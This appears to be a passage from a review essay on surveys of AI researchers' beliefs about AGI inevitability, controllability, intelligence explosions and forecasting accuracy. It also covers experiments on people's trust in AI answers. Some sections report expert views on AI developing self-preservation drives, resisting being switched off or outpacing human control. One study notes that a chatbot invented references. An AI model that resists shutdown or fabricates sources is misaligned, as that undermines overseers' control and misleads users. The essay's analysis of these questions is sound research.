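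The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests), compared with 1% of those who did not. In the first group 2% named hype, compared with 10% in the second. Worry is weaker evidence against fatalism than the wish for speed, because people also worry about things they can do nothing about.

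The believers who want speed may well be different people from those who fear catastrophe, since only one believer in twenty named existential risk or alignment. This could explain why believers as a group are both keener on speed and more worried about extinction.

Believers may want more speed for several reasons. They may think that if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, their own side should get there first. In that case the belief does affect how they respond to risk, but it makes restraint look pointless to them rather than making them passive. Or they may already have been enthusiastic about AI, and think AGI is inevitable because they want it. Or they may be more impressed by what AI can do. Researchers who are impressed by AI will tend to expect AGI, to think that both its benefits and its dangers are large, and to see less hype. This last explanation is the simplest, because it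 also covers the answers about hype, but the survey can't show that it is right.

Researchers generally answered as if people still had control over AI. More than 65% wanted some limit on companies' use of publicly available text and images to train their models, and 67% agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for the effects. Since 51% thought AGI inevitable, at least 18% of respondents must have held both that view and the view that creators are responsible, if everyone answered both questions. That is at least a third of those who thought AGI inevitable.

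O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to respond. This could easily have raised or lowered the 51% figure. It is less likely to have produced the whole gap between 2% and 10% on hype, since believers and disbelievers would need to have responded for quite different reasons. The team also compared many categories of worry across five characteristics of the respondents, and with that many comparisons a few small differences will look significant by chance. The gap on hype is therefore safer to rely on than, say, the finding that believers worry more about privacy (5% against 2%), even though the team calculated that chance alone would very rarely produce the privacy difference.

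### Tools and agents

The question about inevitability concerns steering AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most useful survey of beliefs about controlling AI systems. It covers 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

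Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", respondents tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people overstate catastrophic risks, and that we can always turn AIs off if they misbehave. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

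| Statement | Agree, all respondents | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
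| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The name of the second cluster is stronger than its contents, since none of the nine statements is that people will be unable to control AI. The closest is the one about turning AIs off, which a person can reject just because of the word "always". An oil engineer can deny that she can always shut off a well without thinking that wells are uncontrollable. The survey therefore shows that many experts doubt that people will always be able to turn AIs off, but it is poor evidence that they think AI is uncontrollable. The 35% who agreed with the statement made a stronger claim than those who rejected it, and if they are wrong, they are overestimating human control of AI systems.

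Respondents who wanted AGI soon agreed more with the statement about turning AIs off, giving it an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who thought we should never build AGI. The UCL survey found a wish for speed among people who think AGI is inevitable, and Field found it among people who think AI is easy to control. Together, these two beliefs form the familiar argument for building AI quickly, but neither survey asked about both, so it's unclear how many researchers hold both.

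Field also asked how well respondents knew some concepts from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

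Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing this research. It is just as plausible that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it than those who find the worry silly. The link was also fairly weak in places. For example, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

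In a small experiment, Field had respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, such as Stuart Russell's argument about AI risk or a magazine article that did not mention AGI, and then rate the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. This is weak evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the scepticism, because respondents read for only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

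The figures for safety researchers need the most caution. Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their average score for each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them.

Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 of its members with a similar result. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. This result is compatible with the UCL survey, because someone can think that AGI is inevitable and also that it needs a new idea.

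The society's survey is already too old to show what the field thinks now. Later in 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and a major machine-learning conference in 2026 planned a workshop on AI that improves itself. Neither event shows that the 76% were wrong, because those respondents were judging whether scaling alone would be enough. The survey also found that 77% would put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, a preference that assumes researchers can choose the aims of their research.

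### Forecasts that leave out the decision

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two of them, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

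Respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption," so their answers are not forecasts of what will happen whatever people decide. A researcher who expected governments to ban such machines in 2040 could reasonably have left the ban out of her answer. For the question about consequences, respondents had to assume that these machines would exist at some point and then say how good or bad the results would be, so their answers don't show that they believed the machines would be built. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

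The question most relevant to steering AI development was what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. They had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they disagreed about whether slowing down would be good even without the usual objection that a rival would carry on. The answers do not show how many thought a slowdown could happen.

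In the 2023 survey, 51% of respondents to a question about control gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group was asked about AI advances causing the same disaster in any way, and 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. The second question covers everything in the first, so its figure should be at least as high if wording had no effect. This gap is small enough to be random variation, but other differences in wording produced larger gaps. Respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave dates around 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a fixed year gave answers that implied 34 years. The forecast date also moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations rather than all tasks, though the two should amount to nearly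 the same thing.

Critics have other objections to these surveys. The UCL team objects that they treat AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and ask for the probability of extinction, which leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. It also notes that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those eager to be heard.

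Grace and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They paid people to take part, kept the subject of the survey vague in the invitation, and checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. They found no differences large enough to change the results much. Only about one in ten respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so it seems unlikely that the survey mostly attracted people committed to a cause. About 15% of those invited took part, roughly twice the response rate of the UCL survey, which didn't pay participants. AI Impacts therefore has the better case about who responded. The critics' objection to the wording is stronger, and Grace and colleagues themselves say that such large wording effects make the forecasts an unreliable guide.

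The two surveys disagree less than they seem to. In the UCL survey, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, which O'Donovan and colleagues offer as a corrective to the attention it gets. But the question was open-ended, the team sorted the answers into 51 categories, and even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 11%. Both surveys could be right, since researchers could regard extinction as a serious possibility and still worry more about something else.

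### AI that builds AI

Interviews let researchers ask people what they mean, which surveys can't do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that does AI research. Eleven of the interviewees were working or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. If an AI system can design a better one, and that one can do the same, progress might speed up until it no longer needs people. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and it is probably the closest thing in the field to a technical account of an unstoppable technology.

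Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves in this way. In 17 interviews, participants worried that development would move faster than our ability to understand or control it. Yet in 16 interviews they also expressed doubts about explosive growth, for example because computing power or good data might run short. Many participants evidently thought an intelligence explosion was worth worrying about without being sure it would happen.

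Participants' views on steering AI development were mostly practical. When interviewers asked about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed, participants were split. Some said that a line precise enough to enforce, such as a score on a particular test, would no longer match the danger it was meant to catch. Others thought a line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. Many of the sceptics preferred rules requiring companies to report their activities. This looks more like ordinary disagreement about policy than fatalism, because people who thought AI development unstoppable would have no reason to argue about which rules work best.

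Some participants came closer to a belief in inevitability when they discussed secrecy. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep their best research systems for their own use. But in three interviews, people doubted that any company could keep its lead for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. This is a belief that knowledge will spread whatever one company decides, and the reasons for it can be checked. Better security could make theft harder, but it would not stop rivals from making the same discoveries.

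The sample was small, and the share who took the risk seriously is probably higher than it would be among AI researchers in general. Some participants had published on self-improving AI, and ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The team did look for people who would disagree, but people who think the whole subject is nonsense were less likely to be found this way or to give an hour to it.

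### Experts who study governments

Foreign policy experts might know some things about politics that AI researchers don't. In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that the experts are "nearly unanimous that no one is steering". Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035, and more than 80% expected the rules to be fragmented.

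The experts' other answers do not quite support that summary. Almost 70% thought that the leading AI companies would be the most powerful actors outside governments by 2035, and one of their main fears was that these companies would gain power over the officials who are supposed to oversee them. These answers imply that people direct AI's development, and that the experts are worried about which people do. More than 70% also thought that a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change, a bleak forecast that still implies governments could act if they were frightened enough. Like Americans who say that their government has done too little, these experts may think governments could do a fair amount more than they expect them to.

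Experts had earlier worried about smaller losses of control. In December 2018, Elon University published the views of 979 experts on AI and the future of people's lives. Of those who chose an answer, 63% thought that most people would be mostly better off. But one of the main concerns was that people would hand over decisions to tools they did not understand and lose their independence and power to choose.

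Such tools have since become common, and the worry remains. In a 2024 Pew survey, nearly half of AI experts said they had little or no control over AI in their own lives. But few researchers in the UCL survey that year put a worry like this first. Overuse, uncritical use, too little human oversight and disempowerment each got between 1% and about 3%. These worries are about people giving up control they could have kept, so they imply almost the opposite of the belief that AI can't be controlled.

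### Are the people closest to AI less sure?

How close each group is to the work may explain why researchers are divided about where AI is going, while executives and politicians often sound certain. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed this idea from his research on nuclear missile guidance. People who produced the knowledge about a missile's accuracy knew its weaknesses and had doubts. People one step away, who supported the programme and relied on the results, were more confident. People who were hostile to the missiles, or committed to another weapon, had the most doubts. Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombers, made the missiles' untested accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

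Uncertainty about a technology is fairly high among the people closest to it, lower among those one step away, and higher again among those further out. MacKenzie (1998) named this pattern after the dip in *The Certainty Trough*. He offered it as a correction to the simpler expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it.

For AI, the pattern would mean that the people who build the systems are unsure about AGI, while the investors, managers and officials who depend on their work are more certain. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support a closely related claim, that "distance lends enchantment". Their survey shows that researchers are divided on AGI, with a quarter taking neither side. But it doesn't show that researchers are less certain than investors, managers and officials, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask those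 groups the same question. They compared researchers with the British public, mainly on risks and benefits. The public is a poor substitute for MacKenzie's committed supporters, and it was less positive about AI than the researchers were. More than a third of the public saw no way for AI to have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) also compared the two groups in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted people by how they saw the risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of the scientists were ambivalent, compared with 21% of the public. Ambivalent here means seeing both high risks and high benefits, which a person can do without being uncertain about either. The scientists were also more often positive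 (21% against 4%) and less often in the group the paper calls ambiguous (29% against 46%). If anything, the scientists seem to have had more definite views than the public.

The interviews about automating AI research test MacKenzie's idea better, because they compare people who work more and less closely with the most advanced systems. The results go against the simplest version of the idea. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. One participant who used to work at such a company attributed the confidence there to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and to having seen earlier objections proved false.

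Participants gave Field and colleagues some less flattering explanations. They said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and the more sceptical participants said that companies have investors to impress. Academics also face pressure, and one PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviews included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, too few to show how much each of these factors matters.

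We can't learn much about AI from the trough until someone decides where each group belongs before looking at its answers. Academics could go at the far end, with Goldwater, since many of them work on approaches that compete with those of the big companies. Their doubts would then be what MacKenzie predicts. But they could equally go near the middle, as people who use the companies' models without building them, and then MacKenzie would predict that they are the most confident group.

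The foreign policy experts are more clearly one step away from AI research, and some of their answers fit the idea that such people are more certain. 46% expected the ability to develop the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors and 54% expected it to spread to dozens, with few in between. They may have been confident as individuals while disagreeing as a group. But AI researchers weren't asked the same question, so the two groups' answers can't be compared.

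The company researchers were confident about the technical path but not about what people would do with the technology. One expected the FBI to raid any company that kept such a system to itself. Another thought that checking whether companies were obeying the rules would be "a nightmare".

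## Whether people overestimate or underestimate what AI can do

Beliefs about what AI can do are easier to check than the belief that AGI is inevitable, because they can turn out right or wrong within a year or two. Researchers can show people an AI system's answers and compare their confidence in those answers with the system's score, or they can collect forecasts of AI progress and compare them with what happens. People mostly trusted AI's answers too much in the experiments and expected too little progress in the forecasts, though there are exceptions to both patterns.

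### Judging an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell when a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is right. They showed 301 American adults, recruited online, 40 questions each with a model's answers, most of them with explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers to multiple-choice exam questions came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and the answers to trivia questions came from GPT-4o mini.

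Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same model 59% to 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was a much better guide. The probability that a model assigns to its answer, which researchers can extract but chatbots don't normally display, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

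Participants seem to have judged the model's answers partly by length. They trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the answer alone, but the extra words did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at telling them apart than people who didn't. In 82% of the multiple-choice responses, participants chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

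Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimate how accurate language models are, but the size of the overestimate depends on which questions the researchers chose. They picked questions so that the models' confidence would range evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who had found chatbots to be right four times out of five would have seemed overconfident in this experiment, even if that estimate was accurate for the chatbots she had used. The finding that people can hardly tell a right answer from a wrong one is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how many answers were right overall.

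GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, PaLM 2 from 2023 and GPT-4o mini from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems people use in 2026. Readers may well still tend to trust long answers, since that habit doesn't depend on the model.

One remedy is to make chatbots express doubt when their internal confidence is low. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which a model's wording ("I am not sure", for example) matched its confidence, people were better at judging whether its answers were right. They still didn't answer the questions any better, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. The remedy also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of this on realistic factual questions, and most results fall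 between 70% and 85% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. In its example, a model that is wrong a quarter of the time could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

### From one success to the next task

People usually judge what an AI system can do after seeing it do only a few things. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good as the first at every task. But a user who sees it solve a few problems may conclude that it can do maths in general and give it all her maths problems. She could then get a higher share of wrong answers than if she had used the first model only for arithmetic.

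In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's estimate for the other.

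When people did generalise, they were sometimes wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of players in a football team. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer a very similar question, which it got wrong. In another case, the model got an economics calculation right and then failed at basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations fitted them. They trained a small language model on the survey data to predict people's beliefs, and scored each of the eight with this formula, averaged over many questions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

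score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. The number α sets how much more it matters to distrust a wrong answer than to trust a right one. A user with a given α relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% confidence when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
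| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models for the relaxed user and last for the cautious one. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. A model that is usually right gives people more reason to trust it, even on questions it gets wrong.

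The ranking for the cautious user deserves little weight, since GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 and the beliefs are predictions of what people would think. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that model. The problem could get worse as AI improves, if users see fewer failures and so have less chance to learn where the remaining ones are.

### Marking AI down

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for a bias against AI. They asked 129 students at a Chinese university to mark two passages on why Chinese children lack critical thinking, one written by a student and the other by Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot that Baidu launched in 2023. On a five-point scale, students who had just heard a lecture on logical argument gave the AI passage an average of 3.46 and the student's passage 3.78. Students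 who hadn't heard the lecture gave them 3.56 and 4.20. In a second round with 233 volunteers, the averages were 3.36 for the AI passage and 3.60 for the student's.

About 90% of the students correctly guessed which passage the AI had written, so prejudice could have lowered its marks, but the student's passage may also have been better. Cun and colleagues had no independent score for either passage and tested only one pair. In a stronger design, everyone would read the same passage, and a random half would be told that a person wrote it.

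The students who preferred the AI passage praised its evidence and didn't notice that the chatbot had invented its references. One of them wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." Those who preferred the student's passage mistook its fluency for logic and didn't notice that it went off topic.

Cun and colleagues also claim that people who think highly of AI's logic scored the AI passage higher. Their table of averages, as labeled, shows the opposite. People who scored the passage higher rated AI's logic at 3.46 out of 6, while people who scored it lower rated AI's logic at 3.76. The labels may be wrong, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence about the effect of prior opinions.

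### Knowing less and wanting it more

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener on using it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that 64% to 74% of people in four polls predicted this, as did all 36 of the insurance executives they asked. Their seven studies mostly found that people who knew less about AI were keener on using it.

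In one study, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test on AI, then said whether they would prefer a person or an algorithm to do things like design a business plan or come up with a funny story. For every ten extra questions someone got right, their preference moved about one point towards the person on a seven-point scale. The link was weaker in a study of 1,000 people that asked about AI products in general, where ten extra right answers out of 17 went with a drop of only 0.4 points.

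Tully and colleagues think people who understand less about AI want more of it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem without feeling anything may find the poem astonishing, while someone who knows that the program is matching patterns will be less impressed. In the study of AI products, people who scored low on the test agreed more that AI "seems like wizardry" and felt more awe.

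This sounds like technology worship, and one might expect these people to overestimate AI. A summary for marketers, the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), warns that stressing AI's magic could have that effect. But in the same study, people who knew less about AI rated it as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or flying a plane. They were also more afraid of what it would do to humanity. So the people most inclined to awe had, on average, the lower opinion of what AI can do. (Nobody compared their ratings with AI's measured performance, so it's unclear whose were more accurate.)

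The result held for students, online workers and a nationally representative sample, and with two knowledge tests. But all seven studies come from the same team, and they measured how much people knew without trying to change it, so they don't show whether teaching people about AI would make them less keen on it. A 27-country comparison found a link in the same direction as the other studies, but the link shrank by about 40% once the team accounted for countries' development.

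Careless answering could also explain the result. People who click through a survey without reading will do badly on a test and land near the middle of a rating scale. If most careful people would rather hear a funny story from a person, the careless ones will look keener on AI. In the study of students, 42% failed a check that they were reading the questions. The result held when the team excluded them, and the later studies used similar checks to screen people, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of it.

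The link also depends on the task. In the last study, Tully and colleagues randomly assigned 1,006 people to consider either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, while people who knew more were keener on it for the others. This fits the idea about magic, since few people find it magical when AI does a task like checking sources.

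### When people avoid algorithms and when they follow them

Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, and "algorithm appreciation" to mean the opposite. Researchers have found plenty of both, and which one they find depends largely on the task. When Tully and colleagues asked 1,099 people about 26 tasks, people favoured AI much more for objective work than for tasks such as predicting whether a joke is funny. The type of task mattered far more than how much a person knew about AI.

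In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues estimate that people had a 46% chance of revising their view of a model after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

People tend to follow a system when they can't see its mistakes. For example, participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues adopted the model's answer four times out of five. They might have deferred to a human expert just as readily, so this isn't quite algorithm appreciation. But it suggests how the same person could be both too trusting and too dismissive of AI. A user who knows no physics will accept a wrong answer about physics because it looks fine to her. If the chatbot then miscounts the letters in a word, she may decide it is useless for other things it does well.

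People can be averse to using AI without doubting its ability. A patient might think a chatbot would explain a diagnosis perfectly well and still want to hear it from a doctor.

### Forecasting the next model

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of AI experts, economists and others. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the panel also includes superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

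According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. The institute had not formally resolved the question, but said the answer would be at least 33%. AI had therefore reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early, and the forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

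A reader who commented on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had each solved one of them, or 7%. A score of 14% means about two problems, and 33% means five. So the median expert expected the best model to solve about one more problem in 2026, but it solved four more. The reader added that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which makes the rise to five look less dramatic.

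Luck could also have helped. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and several companies were trying. But the panel had to predict the best score anyone would get, so a good forecast would have allowed for luck. A quarter of the superforecasters did expect more, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

An older contest with more questions produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to AI achievements that later happened.

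| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Unlikely things happen, and these four outcomes aren't independent, since the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. The contest also closed a month before ChatGPT came out. Still, both groups' forecasts were too low in every row, and the superforecasters' were lower each time. They weren't generally pessimistic about technology, since the same people expected machines to capture at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

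Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecaster was about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on tests of operating a computer and fixing software, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, suspects that some forecasters considered how hard the cybersecurity test seemed and ignored how quickly scores were already rising.

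People who expect very fast progress also get things wrong. Several staff of the AI Futures Project, a group known for such forecasts, entered a contest to forecast AI progress during 2025. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group reports that Jonas Vollmer came tenth out of 413 and Thomas Larsen sixteenth. Both beat most forecasters on the cybersecurity test. But relative to other forecasters, Vollmer did worst on fixing software and Larsen on AI research, and in those areas they had predicted more progress than there was.

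The evidence that people underestimate AI is good but not uniform, and it comes mostly from tests with fixed questions. It doesn't show that the heads of AI companies are right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those executives' predictions about superintelligence, most of which haven't come due. But the panel has been moving in their direction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

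### High estimates without worship

The same person can overestimate what AI does now and underestimate how much it will improve. A lawyer might ask a chatbot to summarise a long judgment, rely on the summary without checking because it is detailed and well written, and miss an error. If a colleague then asks whether AI will be able to draft a whole contract unaided in two years, she might say no because she tried it last month and the result was a mess. She may be underestimating progress by judging the next two years from last month's failure.

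These errors are about different things, so one doesn't cancel the other, and faster progress doesn't excuse her for not checking the summary. No one knows how many people make both errors, because the experiments tested members of the public on single answers, while the contests mostly tested experts on trends.

Critics of technology worship sometimes treat a high estimate of AI's abilities as a symptom of it. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics by 2025. Someone who gave it an even chance would have sounded to them like a believer. She could have reached that estimate through religious enthusiasm or by extrapolating from past progress, and you can't tell which from the estimate alone. Her response if AI missed the date would reveal more. The AI Futures Project's staff published the questions on which they had been too optimistic, which people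 don't usually do with an article of faith.

People who rate AI's abilities highly can also disagree about whether anyone could have stopped the work or could control the result. In the 2022 contest, the people who made the most accurate short-term predictions were about as worried about human extinction as everyone else.

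## What experiments show about inevitability and the will to act

Critics of technology worship fear that people who believe AI can't be stopped will give up trying to influence it. Surveys are a poor test of this. In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were keener than their colleagues on developing it quickly, but they may have felt that way before they came to think it inevitable. To measure the belief's effect, researchers have to tell a randomly chosen group that an outcome is certain and compare them with people who weren't told. Psychologists have done this with speed limits and tried similar things with elections and tuition fees, but have done much less with AI.

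### Liking what looks likely

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people adjust their wishes to fit what they expect. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and on the Stanford campus. Each person read a forecast that supposedly came from experts with an excellent record. The five versions ranged from Al Gore winning 51% to 43%, through a tie, to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a scale from 1 to 9.

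Republicans who read that Gore was ahead viewed a Gore presidency more favourably, and a Bush presidency less favourably, than Republicans who read that Gore was behind. Democrats also rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose, and they rated Bush higher, though the change for Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise an expected outcome only if they care about it.

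Readers of an election forecast also learn what other people want, so some of them may have been following the crowd. The second experiment avoided this problem. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or very small rise or cut in tuition fees. Students minded a large rise less when it was more likely and were less keen on a large cut when it was less likely. The odds made no difference to how they felt about small changes.

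Students still much preferred tuition cuts to rises. If people respond to AI in the same way, someone who dreads AGI might dread it a little less after hearing that it is probably coming, but she wouldn't start to look forward to it. She also might not fully believe the forecast. Kay and colleagues gave the tuition forecasts to a separate group of students and asked how likely the change was. On a nine-point scale, those who had read "80%" rated the likelihood at only 6.0 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who had read "20%".

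The main tuition experiment had twelve versions, and only about 17 students read each one, so the size of the effect is uncertain. There does not seem to be a direct replication of either experiment. Both also measured what people found desirable, not what they would do, and a Republican who has come to like Gore slightly more can still vote for Bush.

### Certain and almost certain

Other psychologists had long found an apparently opposite effect, called reactance, in which restricting people's freedom to do something makes them want it more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people accept a restriction if it is certain and resist it if it might still fail.

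In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who read that the law was definite liked the lower limits more, and those who read that it depended on a vote liked them less, though this second difference was only marginally significant. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

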